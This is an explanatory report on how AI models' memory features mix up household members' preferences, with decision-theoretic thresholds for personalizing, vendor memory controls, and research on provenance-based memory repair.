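A small common store would avoid that repetition. It might hold the bin day, the number of people at dinner and "no peanuts in shared meals", without identifying who has the allergy. Tastes, messages and most health information would stay in the private stores. The assistant would use only the common store for a guest or anyone else it can't identify.

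A note should enter the common store only if its owner agrees, or if a parent agrees on behalf of a young child. In the *PiSAs* tests, partly shared memory made agents' work more complete but more than tripled violations of access limits. If the assistant filled the common store by itself, the store could gradually become the merged profile it was meant to replace.

Some users have asked for this kind of separation. One interviewee wanted to "switch identities" between sets of memories, and another wanted the assistant to "distinguish personas". Zhang and colleagues recommend separate memory "workspaces", none of which a new conversation would use until the user chooses one. In *Multi-Profile Memory and Separate Interaction Styles in ChatGPT*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, Igor asked for several profiles under one account to prevent "memory mixing" between parents and children.

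The closest equivalent in ChatGPT is to use two accounts. Komando (2026) explains in *How to keep your work ChatGPT and personal ChatGPT apart* that people can stay signed in to both and switch with a tap. This could suit two adults who share a tablet, if they remember to switch. It doesn't help Tom's daughter if she is too young for her own account.

### When to give a general answer

Even with good labels, the assistant will sometimes be unsure whether a note belongs to the person asking. It can then use the note, ask the person, or give an unpersonalized answer, which is a form of abstention.

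Let p be the probability that the note belongs to the person asking, and count an unpersonalized answer as worth 0. Using the note gains b if it belongs to that person and costs c if it doesn't. On average, using it is worth

p × b − (1 − p) × c

This is above zero only when

p > c / (b + c)

Suppose b is 1 and c is 4, so that a mistake does four times as much harm as a correct guess does good. The threshold is then 4 / 5 = 0.8. At p = 0.9, using the note is worth 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. At p = 0.7, it is worth 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5, so the assistant should leave the note out, even though it probably has the right person.

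The threshold depends on what the assistant is about to do. The values below are only illustrations.

| Use of the note | Gain if right (b) | Cost if wrong (c) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play the jazz someone likes | 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Choose a restaurant to suit someone's diet | 1 | 4 | 0.80 |
| Suggest a medicine based on someone's health record | 1 | 99 | 0.99 |
| Leave out peanuts because of someone's allergy | 99 | 1 | 0.01 |

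The assistant should be surer who it is talking to when acting on the wrong person's preference could do more harm. A wrong song is easily skipped, but a medicine that is safe for Tom could harm his wife. Some medical notes are still worth acting on when the assistant is unsure whose they are. If it has a note of a peanut allergy, it should leave peanuts out of a recipe even when the allergy probably belongs to someone else, because including them could be disastrous if somebody present is allergic, and leaving them out does little harm if nobody is. It should be much more careful about explaining why, since that could reveal private information.

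The rule can also favour whoever uses the assistant most when identification is poor. Tom makes 300 of the family's 600 yearly requests to the kitchen speaker, and his daughter makes 100. If the speaker can't identify who is talking, the chance that it is Tom is 0.5, which is enough to play his jazz. The chance that it is his daughter is 0.17, so the speaker would never play her music.

Asking is worthwhile when it does less harm than the mistakes it prevents. If the user answers truthfully, asking is worth p × b − k, where k is the inconvenience of the question. That beats a general answer when p is above k / b, and beats using the note without asking when p is below 1 − k / c. With k at 0.25, the assistant should ask about the restaurant whenever p is between 0.25 and about 0.94. It should never ask before playing a song, because at that value the question is as bad as a wrong choice. Asking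 "Who is this?" is safer than asking "Are you the one taking antidepressants?"

The software's probabilities for who is speaking have to be calibrated, so that identifications given a probability of 0.8 are right about 80% of the time. A similarity score of 0.62 between two voiceprints isn't a 62% probability that they belong to the same person. Given the error rates on real recordings, a voice match may be good enough for choosing music but not for medical advice.

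Estimating b and c is harder. *Personalization in Practice* (Wang, Beeghly and colleagues) surveyed 1,200 Americans in 2025 about which of 60 chatbot questions they wanted personalized answers to. About 66% wanted them when asking what to make for dinner, compared with an average of 41% for health questions, 31% for legal questions and 21% for two questions about Python code. These figures don't measure how much personalization helps people or how much harm a mistake would do, but they still support different defaults for different subjects.

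No default would suit everyone. When Wang and colleagues asked people to write instructions for a chatbot, 22% didn't want work or professional topics personalized, and 9% wanted personalization only for work. Personalization may also make little difference when the assistant has identified the right person. ChatGPT recommended both Italian and Mexican food to 378 of 387 people who asked it for cuisines, so most of them would have lost little by getting a general answer.

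Who sets b and c also matters. A company may gain from personalization without suffering from its mistakes, which gives it a reason to set the threshold too low. Users should be able to raise the threshold, at least for health, money and messages sent in their name.

### Trail, a home assistant with separate preferences

Trail, a smart-home system that Masood, Vasisht and Gupta presented in *TRAIL* (November 2026), combines several of these safeguards. It runs entirely on a computer in the home and stores each user's preferences separately. A preference can also be tied to a situation. If someone says they like the bedroom light at 40% while reading, Trail stores the device, the value and the word "reading". When that person later asks for their usual setting and mentions reading, Trail uses 40%. A brightness stated in the request always overrides the stored one.

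Trail also remembers what each person calls things, so "the front light" can mean the hallway light to one person and the porch light to another. If a name matches several devices, it asks which one the user means. People can correct a mistake or tell Trail to forget a preference, and it asks for clarification if it can't work out what to store.

To carry out a request, Trail chooses a room, a device and an action from the options available in that home. It multiplies together its confidence values for the three choices and refuses if the result is below 0.27. With confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the result is 0.216, so it would refuse.

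Masood and colleagues chose the 0.27 threshold using a set of validation requests. Under the abstention rule, that value makes sense if a wrong action does about 0.37 times as much harm as a right one does good. That seems reasonable for a lamp, but ovens and front doors, which they give as examples of why mistakes matter, should have much higher thresholds.

In 100 simulated conversations, Trail handled 75.6% of the requests involving memory correctly, compared with 27.7% when its memory was off. A fine-tuned language model with the whole conversation in its prompt scored 42.5%. Memory raised Trail's median response time from 0.172 to 0.215 seconds, a delay users would be unlikely to notice.

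However, each conversation had only one user, so the experiment shows that the stored preferences are useful but does not show that Trail keeps different people's preferences separate. Trail also needs something else to identify the speaker. Because it identifies the situation from the words of the request, it would apply a preference tied to a bad mood only if the user mentioned the mood.

### What ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini offer

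When someone borrows an account, the assistant should not use the owner's memories in the new chat or save anything from that chat to the owner's memory. Some of the available controls prevent only one of these.

| Control | Keeps existing memories out of the chat | Keeps the chat out of later ones |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT temporary chat, set to "Unpersonalized" | Yes | Yes |
| ChatGPT temporary chat with personalization on | No | Yes |
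| ChatGPT project with project-only memory | Yes, except the project's own | Yes, except within the project |
| Claude project, default settings | No | No |
| Claude project with "Use account memory" off | Yes, except the project's own | Yes, except within the project |
| Gemini chat with Personal Intelligence off | Yes | No |

Turning off Personal Intelligence stops Gemini from using past chats and connected apps in the current conversation, but Google warns that Gemini may still use that conversation to personalize a later one. Tom's brother would need a temporary chat to keep his curry order out of Tom's history. Claude's incognito chats also stay out of its memory and the chat history.

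ChatGPT users have to decide before starting a temporary chat whether it will be personalized. If they later save the chat, it becomes a regular one, and OpenAI says ChatGPT may then use it to personalize future responses. Like a profile picker, these controls work only if somebody remembers to use them.

A family could create a separate project for each person. In Claude, they would first have to change a setting because, according to Anthropic, a project normally draws on memory from ordinary chats, and ordinary chats can draw on the project's memory. Separate projects also don't give family members privacy from each other, because anyone who can open the account can open all of them.

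The assistants have become better at showing what they remember. Claude lists its memories by topic, and users can read, edit or delete each one. ChatGPT provides a summary, but OpenAI says the summary may leave out details that ChatGPT can still use. One interviewee in the 2025 study complained that ChatGPT "won't tell you which memory was used". ChatGPT can now list sources below a response, such as a past chat or an email, though the list may be incomplete. Gemini may show a "Your saved info" label, but Google says the label is sometimes wrong.

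A user who checks these lists can spot a misattributed note. If a restaurant suggestion cites a chat that Tom doesn't remember, he may realize that his daughter wrote it. But the lists wouldn't show him which other notes are hers.

### Excluding a playlist instead of a person

Streaming services offer a simpler remedy by letting people remove items from the record without saying who chose them. Spotify's *Exclude from Your Taste Profile* (2023) explains that the company built this control because people played music to fall asleep, played it for others or shared their accounts. The engineer who started the project found that sleep music made up more than 30% of their own listening and was filling their recommendations.

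When a user excludes a playlist, Spotify discounts both past and future plays from it. If it discounted only future plays, someone who had played white noise every night for a year would wait months to see a difference. The engineers made the change in the few central systems that describe each listener's taste, so it applied automatically to most recommendation features.

By October 2023, more than 20 million people had used the control, and on average they listened to about 4% more recommended music than before. Because these people chose to use it, the 4% increase doesn't show how much others would benefit. The number of users does suggest that many listeners will correct a profile when it takes one tap.

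Spotify now lets people exclude individual tracks as well. According to Spotify's *Exclude a playlist or track from your taste profile*, an exclusion takes effect within 48 hours. A song from an excluded playlist still counts if a child plays it elsewhere in the app. Netflix lets users hide titles from a profile's viewing history. *How to hide titles from viewing history* explains that Netflix then stops using those titles for recommendations unless someone watches them again.

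The help pages for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini don't describe a similar button that marks a past chat as somebody else's and removes its influence everywhere. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" makes the assistant less likely to bring something up, but the original chat or file remains. Users can also mark a source as irrelevant or delete the chat. An exclusion button would suit a conversation that a guest had from start to finish, but if Tom had discussed both his own diet and his wife's in one chat, it would remove the information about his diet too.

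Spotify's *A New Era of Personalization* describes a newer tool that shows listeners a description of their taste and lets them correct it in their own words. The Next Web's *Spotify lets you edit your own algorithm with new Taste Profile feature* (2026) reported in March that a trial would begin in New Zealand. Correcting this description is closer to editing an assistant's memory, and it has the same drawback that people must notice a mistake before they can correct it.

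### Repairing a merged profile

Deleting a wrong note may not remove what the assistant learned from it. Suppose Tom's daughter types "I'm vegetarian" in March, and the assistant saves this as a fact about Tom. In April, it writes a summary describing Tom as a vegetarian who cooks for three. In May, it uses the summary to make him a regular shopping list. Deleting the March note leaves the original chat, the summary and the list in place.

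Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all warn users that information deleted from one place can remain in another. Anthropic says that deleting a conversation doesn't delete the memories Claude made from it. OpenAI tells users to delete both the saved memory and the chat where they first shared the information, and to check summaries, archived chats, files and connected apps. Google tells users to delete the relevant chats and disconnect the app containing the information, because Gemini could find it again in whichever remains.

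Assistants also use old memories to write new ones. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) reports a test in which a memory system wrote 967 memories from 2,795 conversational turns. The system may not record which old memories a new one drew on. One popular memory tool, mem0, copied the text of deleted memories into a history table.

In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent could still reveal information after its source was deleted. They gave the agent an invented secret, let it build a summary, and deleted the original message. In their main test, the agent revealed the secret about two thirds of the time when asked directly once. Agents that had never received the secret never produced it. When they deleted or rebuilt every summary based on the original message, the agent no longer revealed the secret.

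Their summaries copied the original text word for word, and the models were small, so the two-thirds figure isn't an estimate for commercial assistants. In another test, the secret remained only as separate parts with a rule for joining them, and three models still reconstructed it in 62% to 99% of cases.

*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) therefore defines deletion as removing both the matching content and everything derived from it. This requires provenance, a record of which earlier messages and notes each memory came from. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, used provenance to repair an agent's memory in four steps. Applied to Tom's account, the procedure would work like this:

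1. The software stops using the March note and everything that came from it, including the summary and the shopping list.
2. It corrects the note so that it describes Tom's daughter.
3. It rebuilds the summary and the list from the corrected note and the unaffected ones. The summary now describes Tom as someone who cooks for three, one of whom is vegetarian.
4. It checks the new versions and starts using those that pass.

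Withdrawing all affected items first prevents the assistant from using a bad summary during the repair. In tests of six existing memory systems, between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items remained available after a source changed. With a complete record of where each item came from, Zhao and colleagues' method reduced this to zero. This follows from the design, which withdraws every item that the record links to the bad one.

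After deletions, the method rebuilt only 22.4% of the potentially repairable withdrawn items in one test and 5.1% in another. After corrections, it rebuilt 45.1% and 33.1%. This suggests that reassigning a misattributed note to the right person would preserve more of a profile than deleting it. The method also skips repairs that aren't worth the resources they require, which used 24% to 43% fewer resources than attempting every repair.

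The experiments began with a known mistake and a complete record of everything that depended on it, but a family with an old merged profile has neither. The family would have to go through the notes, starting with the ones that could do the most harm, and decide who each one is about. The assistant could help by showing the date and original conversation beside each note. It should stop using any note that nobody recognizes, rather than assigning it to the account holder by default.

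If the profile is too mixed up to sort out, starting again may be easier. Claude's reset permanently deletes all its memories, including those in projects. ChatGPT users can delete the information in their summary and turn memory off, but their past chats remain. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT may learn from those chats again if the user turns memory back on, so the old mixture could return unless the family also deletes the chats. Before a reset, family members could copy the notes they recognize into separate accounts. Anthropic offers an experimental tool for exporting and importing memories.

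### What developers should measure

There is no established standard for reporting how often an assistant confuses its users. The following proposal is an inference from the studies above. A developer should report:

- how many saved notes describe the wrong person, how many prompts contain someone else's note, and how many actions rely on one
- how often the system merges two people or splits one person into two
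- whether its stated confidence matches how often it is right
- how often it asks a question or gives a general answer because it is unsure
- how many notes, summaries and saved procedures still contain a mistake a day and a week after someone corrects it

The results should be broken down by household member. If Tom makes most of the requests, a good average could hide that half of his daughter's notes are wrong. The number of general answers also matters, because an assistant that never personalizes would make no attribution errors.

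Developers should also score the results with several penalties for a mistake. Suppose one assistant personalizes 90 of 100 answers and gets 85 right, while a more cautious one personalizes 60 and gets 59 right. If a right answer gains 1 point and a mistake loses 4, the first assistant scores 85 − 20 = 65 and the second scores 59 − 4 = 55. If a mistake loses 20, the scores are −15 and 39. The first assistant would be the better choice for restaurant suggestions, and the second for anything where a mistake could seriously harm someone.

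Small tests can't show that serious mistakes are rare. If a system makes no errors in n independent tests, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. A developer would need about 3,000 tests without an error to show that the rate is below one in a thousand. The tests should include siblings, borrowed phones and people with colds, and should take place in real homes where everyone has agreed to record who made each request.
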